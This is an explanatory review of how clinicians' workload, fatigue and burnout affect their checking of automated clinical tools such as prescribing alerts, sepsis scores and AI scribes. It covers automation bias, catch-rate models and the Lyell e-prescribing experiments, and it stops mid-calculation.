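# How clinicians' workload and wellbeing affect their supervision of automated tools

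## The tools clinicians supervise, and what workload and burnout mean

Hospitals and clinics use software that warns, interprets, recommends or drafts, while a doctor, nurse or pharmacist stays responsible for the result. For example, a family doctor might finish a full clinic at ten past six with twenty-two draft notes to read and sign, all written by software that listened to the consultations. One note lists penicillin as a drug the patient tolerates, though the patient described a rash. If the doctor misses the error, probably nobody will look at that line again until somebody prescribes from it. One question is whether a full clinic, a short night or a year of exhaustion makes the doctor less likely to notice. Another is whether the software, which hospitals often buy to relieve this same doctor, lightens the work or replaces typing with checking.

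Software of this sort is an automated clinical tool. Clinicians supervise it by checking its output before acting on it, signing it or sending it. Supervision can be only a glance. Verification takes more work because it means comparing the output with independent evidence, such as the chart, the image or a drug reference. A clinician can verify the penicillin line by opening the allergy list, but not by rereading the line, because the sentence reads perfectly well.

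### Four kinds of tool

Prescribing alerts are probably the most familiar of these tools. When a clinician enters an order, software compares the drug with the patient's recorded allergies, other medicines, age and kidney function, and interrupts with a warning if a rule matches. A warning that two drugs both raise potassium may be correct but irrelevant to someone who has taken both for years with normal blood tests, so the clinician has to judge whether it applies to this patient. The clinician also has to judge whether an order is safe when no alert appears, because an allergy that nobody recorded cannot trigger one.

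Image-reading software marks suspicious areas on a scan or attaches a probability to a finding. The radiologist can check this output against the scan itself, which is on the same screen. The radiologist has to decide whether each marked area is a real finding and search the unmarked parts of the image.

Risk scores combine vital signs, laboratory results and chart entries into one number, and they page a nurse or doctor when the number crosses a threshold. Many hospitals use them for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The number alone doesn't show whether an alert is right, so the clinician has to go to the patient and look for another explanation, such as a fast pulse from pain. Scores vary a lot in how much weight they deserve. Sucharitrak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States*, cites an outside test of one sepsis model in clinical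 use that found an area under the curve of 0.63, where the developers had reported 0.76 to 0.83. This measure is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, and a coin toss would score 0.5. At 0.63, the model ranks more than a third of such pairs in the wrong order.

The last kind of tool drafts text. An AI scribe listens to a consultation and writes the clinical note, while other software drafts replies to messages that patients send through a hospital's online portal. The clinician has to look for things the patient said that are missing, things in the note that nobody said, and details that have changed (the left knee for the right, "denies chest pain" for "reports chest pain"). The clinician can check a reply against the chart, but the main evidence for a note is often the doctor's own memory of the conversation, which fades as the day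 goes on. Sucharitrak notes that doctors in one randomised trial of scribes had to correct clinically significant errors.

The effect of inattention depends on the tool. If a doctor dismisses a prescribing alert without reading it, their own decision stands, whether right or wrong, whereas signing a drafted note unread means accepting the software's version.

Drafting is also where use has grown fast. The American Medical Association (AMA) surveyed 1,692 US doctors in January and early February 2026 for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). Of those who answered the question on use, 72% had brought at least one AI application into their practice, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. AMA's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, gives the more widely circulated figure of 81% as the share of doctors who use AI. In the full report,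 81% is the share with "any awareness or use", which includes a further 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offers. AMA did not offer "unsure" as an answer in 2023, so comparing 81% with that year's 38% overstates the growth. Comparing 72% with 38% is fairer and still shows close to a doubling, although AMA also lengthened its list of applications over that period.

Broken down by use, the same survey gives these shares of doctors:

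| Use in practice | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, charts or visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Summaries of a patient's chart | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to patients' messages | 9% | 19% |
| Assistive diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

The AMA gives no figures for prescribing alerts. It surveyed only doctors, so its numbers leave out the nurses who answer sepsis pages and the pharmacists who clear drug warnings.

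### Workload, cognitive load, fatigue and burnout

These four have different causes, and one can be high while another is low in the same person on the same day. People treat them as the same thing in everyday talk and in some of the research.

Workload is the amount of work and the time allowed for it. Researchers can measure it by counting patients per session, patients per nurse, messages per day, or minutes spent in the record after hours. Sucharitrak cites a study in which observers timed doctors at work and found that they spent two hours on record-keeping and paperwork for every hour of direct patient care.

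Cognitive load is the mental effort a task takes at a given moment. A vaccination clinic can be very busy and undemanding, while a single patient with failing kidneys and eleven medicines can absorb all the attention a pharmacist has. The usual measure is the NASA-TLX (Task Load Index), a questionnaire that psychologists at the US space agency developed in the 1980s. Despite the "load" in its name, it records how demanding a task felt, which is a separate matter from how much work there was. People rate six things from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time demand, effort, frustration, and how poorly they think they performed. In the full version they also go through all fifteen pairs of these and pick the one in each pair that contributed more. Each rating then gets a weight equal to the number of times the person picked it, and the score is

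score = (sum of weight × rating) ÷ 15

If a nurse rates mental demand 80, time demand 70, effort 60, frustration 50, performance 30 and physical demand 10, with weights of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, the weighted score is 990 ÷ 15, or 66. Many researchers skip the weighting and take the plain average, which here is 50. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version produced it, and there is no agreed score above which a clinician counts as overloaded. The questionnaire is most useful for comparing the same people under two conditions, such as with and without a tool.

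Fatigue is a drop in alertness caused by lost sleep, many hours awake or a long stretch at one task, and rest largely reverses it. Researchers measure fatigue by logging hours of sleep, asking people to rate their sleepiness, or counting slow responses on a test in which people press a button whenever a signal appears.

Burnout is a lasting state with three parts: emotional exhaustion, detachment from patients and a reduced sense of accomplishment. It does not track current pressure very closely. *Burnout Trends Among US Health Care Workers* (Mohr, Elnahal and colleagues, 2025) analysed yearly surveys of staff at the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs 172 medical centres for US military veterans. The share reporting high work stress from COVID-19 fell from 32.0% in 2020 to 26.9% in 2021, while burnout rose from 30.9% to 35.4%. By 2023 stress had fallen to 21.4%, and burnout,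 after peaking at 39.8%, was back at 35.4%, still above its pre-pandemic level. The surveys were anonymous, so researchers cannot follow individuals from year to year, but the pattern fits Mohr and colleagues' suggestion that burnout develops and improves more slowly.

Burnout can occur without tiredness or a heavy workload, and a doctor who is content at work can still be dangerously tired at the end of a night shift. Researchers can increase volunteers' workload within an afternoon by giving them more cases, a harder task or less time, but they can't assign burnout to half of a group. Most of what they know about burnout, including its association with medical error, therefore comes from comparing people who also differ in other ways.

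### How researchers score burnout, and how common it is

The standard questionnaire is the Maslach Burnout Inventory. Its version for people in caring jobs has 22 statements, and respondents rate how often each is true of them, from 0 ("never") to 6 ("every day"). Nine statements concern exhaustion (0 to 54 points), five concern detachment, which the inventory calls depersonalisation (0 to 30), and eight concern accomplishment (0 to 48, where lower is worse). A common cut-off for high exhaustion is 27 points, which is an average answer of 3, or "a few times a month". The cut-off is a convention among researchers, not a diagnosis.

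There is also no fixed rule for combining the three scores. According to the 2025 review *Prevalence and correlates of depression, anxiety, and burnout among physicians*, some researchers call a doctor burnt out if any one of the three is in the bad range, and others require all three. The two rules can give very different burnout rates. The 2026 review *Digital health interventions for reducing occupational burnout in nurses* cites a meta-analysis in which 31% of nurses had high exhaustion, 18% had high depersonalisation and 19% had low accomplishment. If those figures described one group of nurses, the any-one rule would label at least 31% of them burnt out, while the all-three rule would label at most 18%.

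The Stanford Professional Fulfillment Index is a newer alternative with 16 items. In *A Brief Instrument to Assess Both Burnout and Professional Fulfillment in Physicians*, Trockel, Bohman and colleagues (2017) designed it to detect change after an intervention, which makes it attractive for trials of new software. Its items cover fulfilment, exhaustion at work and disengagement from people, each answered on a scale from 0 to 4. The usual cut-off for burnout is an average of 1.33 across the exhaustion and disengagement items. The burnout score does not include low accomplishment, so results on this index and the Maslach inventory are related but not directly interchangeable.

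Recent figures on clinician burnout come from surveys of quite different populations. The AMA's *National physician burnout survey* covers a series on US doctors that goes back to 2011. *Physician burnout rate continues to decline, falling to nearly 42%* (Berg, 2026) reports results from nearly 19,000 responses at 106 health systems and other organisations that chose to take part. *Profiling Nurses who Experience High Levels of Burnout* (Smiley, 2026) describes a national survey of US nurses. NHS Employers' *NHS Staff Survey 2025* (2026) covers all kinds of staff in England, both clinical and non-clinical.

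| Source | Who answered | Who counts as burnt out | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMA | US doctors, 2023 | At least one symptom | 45.2% (62.8% in 2021) |
| Berg | Doctors at participating US organisations, 2025 | At least one symptom | 41.9% (48.2% in 2023) |
| Mohr and colleagues | VHA primary care doctors, 2023 | Either of two symptoms, weekly or more | 56.5% |
| Mohr and colleagues | VHA pharmacists, 2023 | Either of two symptoms, weekly or more | 45.0% |
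| Mohr and colleagues | VHA registered nurses, 2023 | Either of two symptoms, weekly or more | 32.6% to 37.5%, by grade |
| Smiley | US nurses, 2022 | Feeling burnt out a few times a week or more | Over 45% (lower in 2024) |
| NHS Employers | All NHS staff, England, 2025 | Describing oneself as burnt out | 31.47% (30.26% in 2024) |

These figures depend on more than the cut-off. The two series on US doctors both count anyone with at least one symptom, yet their 2023 figures differ by three points, presumably because they reached different doctors. Among nurses, the national survey used the stricter cut-off, yet its 2022 figure is higher than the one for any grade of VHA nurse that year. This may be partly because of who replied. In 2023, 74.3% of eligible VHA staff responded, whereas Smiley puts the response to the mailed nurse questionnaire at nearly 15%. NCSBN, the US council of nursing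 regulators, explains in its *2024 Study Highlights* that the results were weighted for age, gender and state, but such weights cannot correct for exhausted nurses being more or less likely to respond. A difference of a few points between two surveys therefore means very little. Still, it seems safe to say that burnout symptoms are common among the people who supervise these tools, affecting between a third and a half of them on most of these counts.

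### How supervision goes wrong

Automation bias means giving a tool's output too much weight instead of looking for evidence oneself. For example, a doctor might read a tool's draft chart summary that attributes a patient's breathlessness to asthma, and never open last month's heart scan.

Two kinds of mistake can follow. A commission error is following a tool's wrong advice, as when a pharmacist approves a dose that the software calculated from an out-of-date body weight. An omission error is missing a problem because the tool did not flag it, as when a radiologist passes over a small lung nodule that the software left unmarked. Knowing about the danger may not protect clinicians much. Sucharitrak cites a randomised trial in which wrong suggestions from a language model impaired the diagnostic reasoning of clinicians who were well versed in AI.

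Automation complacency is checking a tool less often or less closely because it usually works. For example, a doctor might read the first forty notes from an automated scribe line by line, find almost no errors, and by the third month read only the treatment plan at the bottom. This is complacency even if no patient has been harmed, because the term refers only to the checking.

Under-reliance, the opposite fault, means ignoring or rejecting correct output. For example, a doctor who has been dismissing pointless warnings all morning also dismisses a correct one about penicillin.

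Measuring supervision requires both the catch rate, which is the share of a tool's errors that the clinician notices and corrects, and the share of correct output that the clinician accepts. The second measure is needed to detect under-reliance. A doctor who fixes 13 of 20 faulty notes has a catch rate of 65%, while a doctor who discards every draft and retypes the notes has a catch rate of 100% but gets no benefit from the tool. On an ordinary ward, nobody knows how many errors were missed, so researchers who want to calculate the catch rate have to plant errors or pay experts to review the same cases.

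## How checking a tool's output works, and where it breaks down

A catch rate measures how many errors a clinician catches, but not why the clinician missed the rest. A doctor who signs a note that is wrong about a penicillin allergy may never have suspected the error, may have meant to check it but run out of time, or may have opened the allergy list and misread it. A heavy workload could plausibly cause one of these failures and have little to do with another.

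### The steps of one check

A full check has five steps: noticing that something needs checking, forming one's own view, finding the evidence, comparing it with the output, and correcting the output if the two disagree.

Noticing that something needs checking takes almost no time, but it does take attention, and the output often gives no prompt. A prescribing alert starts the check by interrupting the doctor. Nothing interrupts the doctor when an alert is missing, or in the case of the line about penicillin, so the doctor has to notice the problem unprompted.

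Forming an independent view means working out what the answer should be before accepting the tool's, which takes thought and sometimes preparation. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), an essay on industrial plants and cockpits, describes operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. A colleague clearing a doctor's inbox lacks the similar feel for the case that the doctor got from holding the consultation.

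Finding the evidence takes time. Opening an allergy list takes seconds, while rereading old letters or ringing another hospital can take many minutes.

People can fail to compare a tool's output with the evidence even when the evidence is on the screen. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of research on how people supervise machines, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) discuss cases of "looking but not seeing", in which someone has the contradicting information in view and follows the wrong advice anyway. Bainbridge noticed something similar in control rooms, where managers made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but operators could write down numbers without noticing what they were.

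Correcting an error takes more time on top of checking for it. Deleting a word is quick, but fixing a wrong dose that has already reached the pharmacy takes a phone call. If a doctor spots a small error and leaves it, the error still counts as missed in the catch rate.

The order in which hurried clinicians drop these steps is inferred rather than measured. Finding the evidence is probably the easiest to give up, because it usually takes the most time and nobody can tell from the signed note whether it was done. Clinicians may lose the independent view even earlier, without deciding to, because a draft gives them an answer before they have started thinking. They then read the output and ask only whether it sounds right, which can feel a lot like checking.

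### The standard hypothesis

Most writers on the subject expect pressure to make checking worse. Biro and Salvador write in *Understanding the AI Wave* (2025), an issue brief for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), that people over-rely on automation "particularly under conditions of time pressure or high workload". They add that clinicians may have to check less carefully to get the relief that the tools are meant to bring. Reviewing every decision may save no time, so the clinicians who save the most are those who defer to the tool, and they also catch the fewest mistakes.

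Challen and colleagues (2019) write in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* that clinicians are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, when several tasks compete for their attention and when their shift is ending. The end of a shift involves fatigue as well as workload.

The AHRQ brief bases its claim about workload on a single review. In *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) gathered studies from many fields, with a focus on health care, and named workload, task complexity and time constraint among the conditions that influence the bias. The review is a fair reason to expect workload to have an effect, but it doesn't show how far the share of errors clinicians catch falls when a clinic adds four patients.

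Reviewers also had little research to draw on. In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) searched work published from 1983 to 2015 and found 40 studies that met their criteria, only six of them in health care. Few of the studies reported whether the bias was statistically significant compared with a control condition. Much of the case for the standard hypothesis therefore comes from theory and experiments about pilots and plant operators.

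### Why rare errors are hard to watch for

Bainbridge's argument starts with an oddity in automated plants. Engineers install a computer because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that the computer is working properly.

People are bad at watching for rare faults. Bainbridge concludes from experiments on vigilance that even a highly motivated person cannot keep their attention on something where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can detect the faults instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails, and operators will not monitor it effectively if it has worked acceptably for a long time.

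The half-hour figure doesn't apply directly to clinics because it comes from people staring at a source of information, whereas a doctor signing notes is reading, scrolling and clicking. In both jobs, though, people put in effort and almost never find anything.

When a computer weighs more information than a person could, and does so faster, the operator cannot follow each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable overall. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". This problem applies to some clinical tools more than others. A radiologist can look at the same scan as the software, while a nurse given a sepsis score built from dozens of chart entries is much closer to the position of Bainbridge's operator.

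Automation also tends to take over the easy parts of a job, which can make the remaining parts harder. Suppose software clears every routine prescription and passes a pharmacist only the doubtful ones. The pharmacist now spends the day on difficult cases, without the routine orders that used to help them know the ward's patients. Thorough checking also adds work. Bainbridge mentions a 1980 study in which computer help made overall performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

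### The flight-simulation experiment

Bainbridge offered arguments but few numbers. Ten years later, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments in which 40 people supervised an unreliable system on a simple flight simulator. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), an earlier report to the US Navy, describes the set-up in detail, as used with 24 adults aged 19 to 43.

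Each person had three jobs on one screen. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred, pumped fuel between tanks to hold the levels steady, and supervised software that monitored four gauges. A gauge went wrong sixteen times every ten minutes. Usually the software detected this, lit a red warning and fixed the fault within four seconds. When the software missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds from the start of the fault to notice the gauge and press a key. The researchers warned everyone that the software was not completely reliable and told them to focus on the target and the fuel.

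The sessions added up to twelve ten-minute blocks, each with 16 faults. For some people, the software detected the same number of faults in every block, either 14 (87.5%) or 9 (56.25%). For others, it alternated between those two levels every ten minutes.

| Condition | Share of the software's failures that people caught |
|---|---|
| Three tasks, constant reliability | 33% |
| Three tasks, varying reliability | 82% |
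| Gauges only | Near 100% |

These averages come from Parasuraman and Manzey's later review. The two groups with three tasks did not differ significantly in the first block, but differed substantially after about twenty minutes. When people only had to watch the gauges, they did equally well whether or not the tool's reliability varied.

Within the constant group, people with the better software and people with the worse software did about equally badly, which surprised the researchers. This suggests that people became less watchful more because the software's accuracy was steady than because it was high. The two groups' performance on the target and fuel tasks did not differ significantly, so the varying group had not succeeded by neglecting those jobs. When the researchers switched off the software's fault detection for the last twenty minutes, the constant group improved but still didn't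 catch up with the varying group.

A rough calculation from these averages shows that people with the better software let more faults through. Software that always detects 14 of 16 faults leaves two per block for the person, who misses 67% of them, or about 1.3. The alternating software leaves an average of 4.5 per block, and the person misses 18% of them, or about 0.8.

This is good evidence that competing tasks can ruin supervision that is nearly perfect without them, but it is weaker evidence about supervision in a full clinic. The researchers varied the number of simultaneous tasks, not the number of patients or the hours worked, and clinicians aren't limited to ten seconds to catch a wrong allergy before it disappears. The instruction to focus on the other two tasks may also explain some of the misses.

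### Where the attention goes

Parasuraman and Manzey explain these results by how people divide their attention. A person with several tasks shifts attention away from the one a tool seems to be handling and towards those that nobody else will do. This usually causes no harm, so the habit grows. On this account, a heavy workload matters because other tasks compete for attention, which doesn't happen when someone has only the gauges to watch.

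Automation complacency and automation bias have been described as overlapping results of the same process. Both occur in experts as well as novices. Simple practice does not cure complacency, and training or instructions do not prevent automation bias. Hospitals often rely on a second signature as a safeguard, but automation bias also affects teams, so a second reader who trusts the same tool may add less protection than hoped.

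In their review, Lyell and Coiera found automation bias even when people were doing a single task, although human factors researchers had commonly thought it occurred only when people juggled several. These single tasks typically involved diagnosis and complicated verification. A pharmacist with an empty queue and one very complex patient could therefore also be at risk. Lyell and Coiera suggest that the mental effort of the decision matters, whether it comes from a crowded screen or from the case itself.

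### Counting the errors that get through

Whatever the cause, the effect on patients depends on three quantities:

missed errors = outputs × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose a doctor signs 20 drafted notes a day, 5% contain an error worth correcting, and the doctor catches 90% of those errors. The doctor then misses 20 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.1 errors a day, or one every ten working days. Now suppose the clinic uses the time saved to add four patients a day, and the busier doctor catches only 75% of errors. The doctor now misses 24 × 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.3 errors a day. The number of missed errors has tripled while the number of notes has risen by a fifth, mostly because the doctor now misses 25% of errors instead of 10%. These figures are invented, and measured error rates in drafted notes vary with what researchers count as an error.

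Halving the tool's error rate to 2.5% would reduce the busy doctor's missed errors to 0.15 a day if the catch rate held. But a doctor who sees half as many errors has less reason to look for them. At 20 notes a day, if the catch rate fell from 90% to 80% as the tool improved, the doctor would miss 0.1 errors a day, the same as before the improvement.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026), a mathematical model of the time people spend checking AI output, shows how this can happen even when everyone behaves sensibly. In its simplest form, each further minute of checking has the same chance of exposing an error that is still there. The chance of having missed an error after t minutes is then e^(−λt), where λ stands for how easily the reader finds errors. With c as the value of a minute, q as the error rate and L as the harm from one missed error, the expected cost of each output is

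cost = c × t + q × L × e^(−λt)

A sensible reader stops checking when the harm that another minute would prevent equals the value of that minute. At that point, the missed errors per output, q × e^(−λt), equal c ÷ (λ × L), which doesn't depend on the error rate q. A tool that makes fewer errors therefore shortens the checking but leaves the number of missed errors unchanged, as long as errors remain common enough to be worth looking for.

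The formula also makes the standard hypothesis precise. If a packed clinic doubles the value of a minute, missed errors double. Making output easier to verify, such as by linking each line of a note to its source, raises λ and so reduces missed errors.

Misjudging a tool's error rate also leads to losses, which are larger when the reader underestimates it. These losses are measured in units of the harm that a correctly informed reader lets through. A reader who believes errors are ten times rarer than they are loses 6.7 units overall, after counting the time saved, while one who believes they are ten times more common loses only 1.4, through unnecessary checking.

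The number of missed errors stays exactly the same as the tool improves only if every minute of checking is equally productive. If the first minute finds most of the errors, the number missed changes as the tool improves. *Counting the Bandages* also used AI reviewers in its experiments, so it is unclear how closely doctors follow the formula.

The number of errors can also rise while the error rate falls, if volume grows fast enough. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on limiting how much AI output people have to approve, gives the example of a review agency where AI triples the number of applications while better screening halves the error rate. Harmful approvals rise by half (3 × 0.5 = 1.5) even if reviewers stay equally careful. They may not, because human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets. *Flow-by-Flow* also cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which keeping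 supervisors vigilant requires higher pay as the AI becomes more accurate.

### The rival prediction

Busy people may instead check selectively and well. A doctor with ninety seconds for a note could skim the family history and focus on the drugs, doses and allergies. That doctor would miss more errors in total but hardly any more that could hurt someone. The formula from *Counting the Bandages* allows for this, since a sensible reader lets through fewer errors of a given kind when the harm L from each one is greater.

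Parasuraman and Manzey discuss a related objection from Neville Moray, who also studied how people supervise machines. A missed failure doesn't prove complacency, because someone who checks a reliable gauge as often as its reliability warrants will still miss some faults between checks. To show complacency, researchers have to compare how often people check with how often they should. On this view, some of the people in the flight simulator may have been following their instructions reasonably.

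*Queue & AI* (2026) models reviewers with a growing backlog and shows both the appeal and the limit of selective checking. The reviewer judges how risky each draft looks, passes those below a threshold without review, and spends more effort on the riskier ones above it. A longer queue raises the threshold because time is scarcer. If the drafts are also getting riskier, perhaps because the patients are sicker, the threshold rises further even though more drafts need careful review.

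Selective checking also fails if the reviewer misjudges which outputs are risky, for example because a smoothly written error looks safe. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (2024) raises the possibility that people under heavy load stop updating their view of a tool and rely on an old judgement of it. The experiment did not test this, because its participants had only one task, classifying ships.

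Experiments have not settled whether workload affects how well people supervise automated tools. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (2025), people who reported a higher workload than others took over less accurately from a highly automated system, but an earlier study had not found this. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), neither harder cases nor interruptions changed the amount of automation bias.

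To test the two predictions fairly, researchers need to plant errors of differing seriousness and control the workload. If the standard hypothesis is right, a heavier workload should lower the catch rate for both dangerous and trivial errors. If busy people choose well what to check, the catch rate should fall mainly for trivial errors.

To allow for false alarms, meaning correct outputs that the clinician wrongly rejects, *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) recommends a measure called d′ (d-prime), which combines them with the catch rate:

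d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal bell curve. A hypothetical pharmacist who catches 90% of errors on a quiet day and wrongly rejects 10% of correct outputs (false alarms) has a d′ of 2.56. On a busy day, the catch rate falls to 75%. If false alarms have also fallen, to 3%, d′ is still about 2.56, so the pharmacist can tell good output from bad as well as before but now wants more evidence before objecting. If false alarms are still at 10%, d′ has dropped to 1.96, and the pharmacist has become worse at telling good output from bad.

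Detecting such a drop takes many cases. With 100 faulty and 100 clean outputs, d′ has a standard error of about 0.25 under the illustrative conditions in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*. At that precision, a fall from 2.56 to 1.96 in one pharmacist would not quite reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. Planting so many errors also changes the task, because a pharmacist who finds an error in every other order will soon check more carefully than anyone does on an ordinary ward.

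## Mental load and errors in electronic prescribing

To find out whether mental load weakens checking, researchers have to plant errors and vary the load. David Lyell, Farah Magrabi, Enrico Coiera and colleagues, in a team led from Macquarie University in Sydney, did this with a simulated prescribing system. They made some cases harder than others and recorded which errors people caught. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reported the errors in 2017, a second paper analysed cognitive load in 2018, and *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019) examined how people checked. All three papers use the same 120 participants, so agreement among them doesn't count as replication.

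### The prescribing task

The participants were medical students in the last two years of their degree, with an average age of 24. Just over half rated their knowledge of medicines as fair, and only seven had any training in electronic prescribing. For each of nine invented patients, they read a short history and a list of medicines, then entered the prescriptions as a junior doctor does when admitting someone to hospital. One medicine on each list was dangerous for that patient, and the students' task was to leave it out and prescribe the rest. A clinical pharmacist rated one of the nine errors potentially lethal, five serious and three significant.

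Each case had correct alerts, wrong alerts or no alerts. Correct alerts warned only about the dangerous medicine. Wrong alerts missed the dangerous medicine and warned about a safe one, which gave the student one chance to make an omission error and one to make a commission error. When the alerts were switched off, the researchers told the students so. Students could always open the relevant page of a standard drug reference, the Australian Medicines Handbook, in the system. The researchers told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always double-check.

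A simple case had three medicines and three other facts that might matter, such as an allergy or a test result, while a hard case had eight medicines and nine other facts. Some simple cases also included an interruption, in which the student had to find three facts, remember them and calculate a dose before going on. Every student did one case in each of the nine combinations of alerts and difficulty.

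### Errors with correct, wrong and no alerts

| Error | Type of case | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed the dangerous medicine | Simple | 45.8% | 7.5% | 79.2% |
| | Simple, interrupted | 54.8% | 8.2% | 79.3% |
| | Hard | 48.3% | 9.2% | 75.0% |
| | All | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Left out a safe medicine | Simple | 3.3% | 4.2% | 69.2% |
| | Simple, interrupted | 6.0% | 1.0% | 59.5% |
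| | Hard | 12.5% | 10.0% | 64.2% |
| | All | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Without alerts, the students missed about half of the dangerous medicines. Correct alerts prevented most of those errors, but when the software was wrong, the students did worse than with no alerts. They caught 22% of the dangerous medicines when the software missed them and 36% when it raised a false alarm. The software was wrong in half of the cases where it was switched on, far more often than the instructions implied, but students could discover this only by checking.

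These figures suggest that an alert system would have to flag roughly 41% of dangerous medicines for students to miss fewer than they did without alerts, assuming they behaved the same way however accurate the system was. The experiment therefore leaves most of the argument for alerts intact, but users are least likely to notice the errors that a good system misses.

### Harder cases and interruptions

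Case difficulty had no statistically significant effect on either measure of automation bias. When the alerts were wrong, students missed the dangerous medicine 4.2 percentage points less often in hard cases than in simple ones, and complied with the false alarm 5.0 points less often.

This null result is limited evidence for several reasons. Students without alerts missed nearly as many errors in simple cases as in hard ones, so the hard cases may not have been hard enough. The team also planned the experiment to detect differences of at least 25 percentage points between wrong alerts and none. Since 79% of students missed the error in simple cases, difficulty could have added at most 21 points. Students could also take longer when they had more to do, and the median time was 2 minutes 45 seconds for a simple case and 5 minutes 25 seconds for a hard one. The experiment therefore increased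 cognitive load without adding the time pressure of a busy clinic.

An earlier experiment by Goddard and colleagues makes the null result a little more convincing, because its participants were working GPs and the cases meant to be hard did prove harder. According to *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, difficulty reduced the GPs' accuracy before they saw any advice but had no effect on commission errors. Those errors were also much rarer than among the students. Patient Safety Solutions, a website on medical error, reports that the advice made doctors switch from a right answer to a wrong one in 5.2% of all cases and improved their decisions in 13.1%. The 5.2% isn't directly comparable with the students' 64%, because it is a share of all cases, including those where the advice was correct. The GPs had also written their own prescription before seeing the advice, so they had an independent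 view to defend.

Interruptions had no clear effect on the students either. When the alerts were wrong, interrupted students missed the dangerous medicine 0.1 percentage points more often and complied with the false alarm 9.7 percentage points less often. These differences could be due to chance. The interruption came while a student was viewing drug information, so the experiment tested whether students could finish a check they had begun, not whether a ringing phone stops a doctor from starting one. The half-finished order also stayed on the screen, and the students had plenty of time to resume it.

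Other research on interruptions has mixed results, and most of it concerns clinicians' own errors rather than a tool's. *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* describes three experiments in which interrupted participants diagnosed no worse than uninterrupted ones. In *Mitigating errors caused by interruptions during medication verification and administration*, a simulation of a chemotherapy clinic, significantly more nurses made errors when interrupted than when left alone. Among interrupted nurses checking the volume of a drug in a syringe, 16 of 18 got it wrong, compared with 11 of 19 after the researchers introduced safeguards. The two studies' results may differ because a syringe, unlike a half-finished order on a screen, doesn't show where the nurse left off.

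Observational studies of real work point in the same direction but can't establish cause. In *Workflow interruption and nurses' mental workload in electronic health record tasks*, more interruption was associated with more errors and near errors, though nurses corrected 68% of the errors themselves. *Distraction-Related Phenomena in Emergency Department Work*, a 2026 review, found that several studies linked interruptions to higher cognitive workload and slower work, but only one linked them to a higher error rate. *Multitasking behaviors and provider outcomes in emergency department physicians* cites an Australian study that linked multitasking to prescribing errors, but describes the wider evidence as inconsistent. Interruptions probably cause slips in tasks that rely on working memory, but it is still unclear whether they also make people defer more to a tool.

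### Lower load among those who missed errors

Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2018) examined whether high cognitive load causes automation bias. Students found the hard cases significantly more demanding, but those who made omission errors reported significantly lower load than those who made none. Reported load did not differ between students who made commission errors and those who did not.

The students who missed the dangerous medicine felt less stretched than the others. This doesn't fit well with the standard hypothesis, because if overload had caused the errors, those students should have felt more stretched. The third analysis examined what the students were doing while they worked, which helps make sense of this result.

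### What the students looked up

The software logged which drug pages each student opened and for how long. Lyell and colleagues excluded the interrupted cases because the interruption came in the middle of a check. Students opened at least one page in 65% of the remaining 720 cases. Thirty-four students did so in every case, and eleven never did.

| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
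| Opened the page on the dangerous medicine | 47.1% | 44.2% | 15.4% |
| Missed the error after opening that page | 35.4% | 7.5% | 45.9% |
| Missed the error without opening it | 57.5% | 9.0% | 82.8% |
| Share of time spent on drug pages, in cases where students opened any | 34.0% | 18.2% | 26.6% |

Alerts reduced the share of time students spent reading about the medicines and changed which medicines they read about. When the alerts were wrong, 15% of students opened the page on the dangerous medicine, while 49% opened the page on the safe medicine that had triggered the false alarm. Students tended to check what the software flagged, which fits the idea that people shift their attention away from whatever a tool seems to be handling.

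Of the students who read the page about a falsely flagged medicine, 46% still left the medicine out, even though the page contradicted the alert. Among those who didn't open the page, 83% left it out. (These percentages match the ones for missed errors in the table by coincidence.) Lyell and colleagues connect cases where students read the page but still complied with "looking but not seeing". They also found that students who complied with a false alarm had spent less of their time on drug pages (23.6%) than those who resisted it (29.7%).

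It is tempting to conclude that wrong alerts did their damage by stopping students from looking things up. A rough calculation suggests that this was less than half of the story. In these cases, students missed 47.1% of the dangerous medicines without alerts and 77.1% with wrong alerts, a rise of 30 points. Suppose that students with wrong alerts had opened the right page as often as students without alerts, and that opening it had helped them as much as it helped those who did:

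0.471 × 45.9% + 0.529 × 82.8% ≈ 65%

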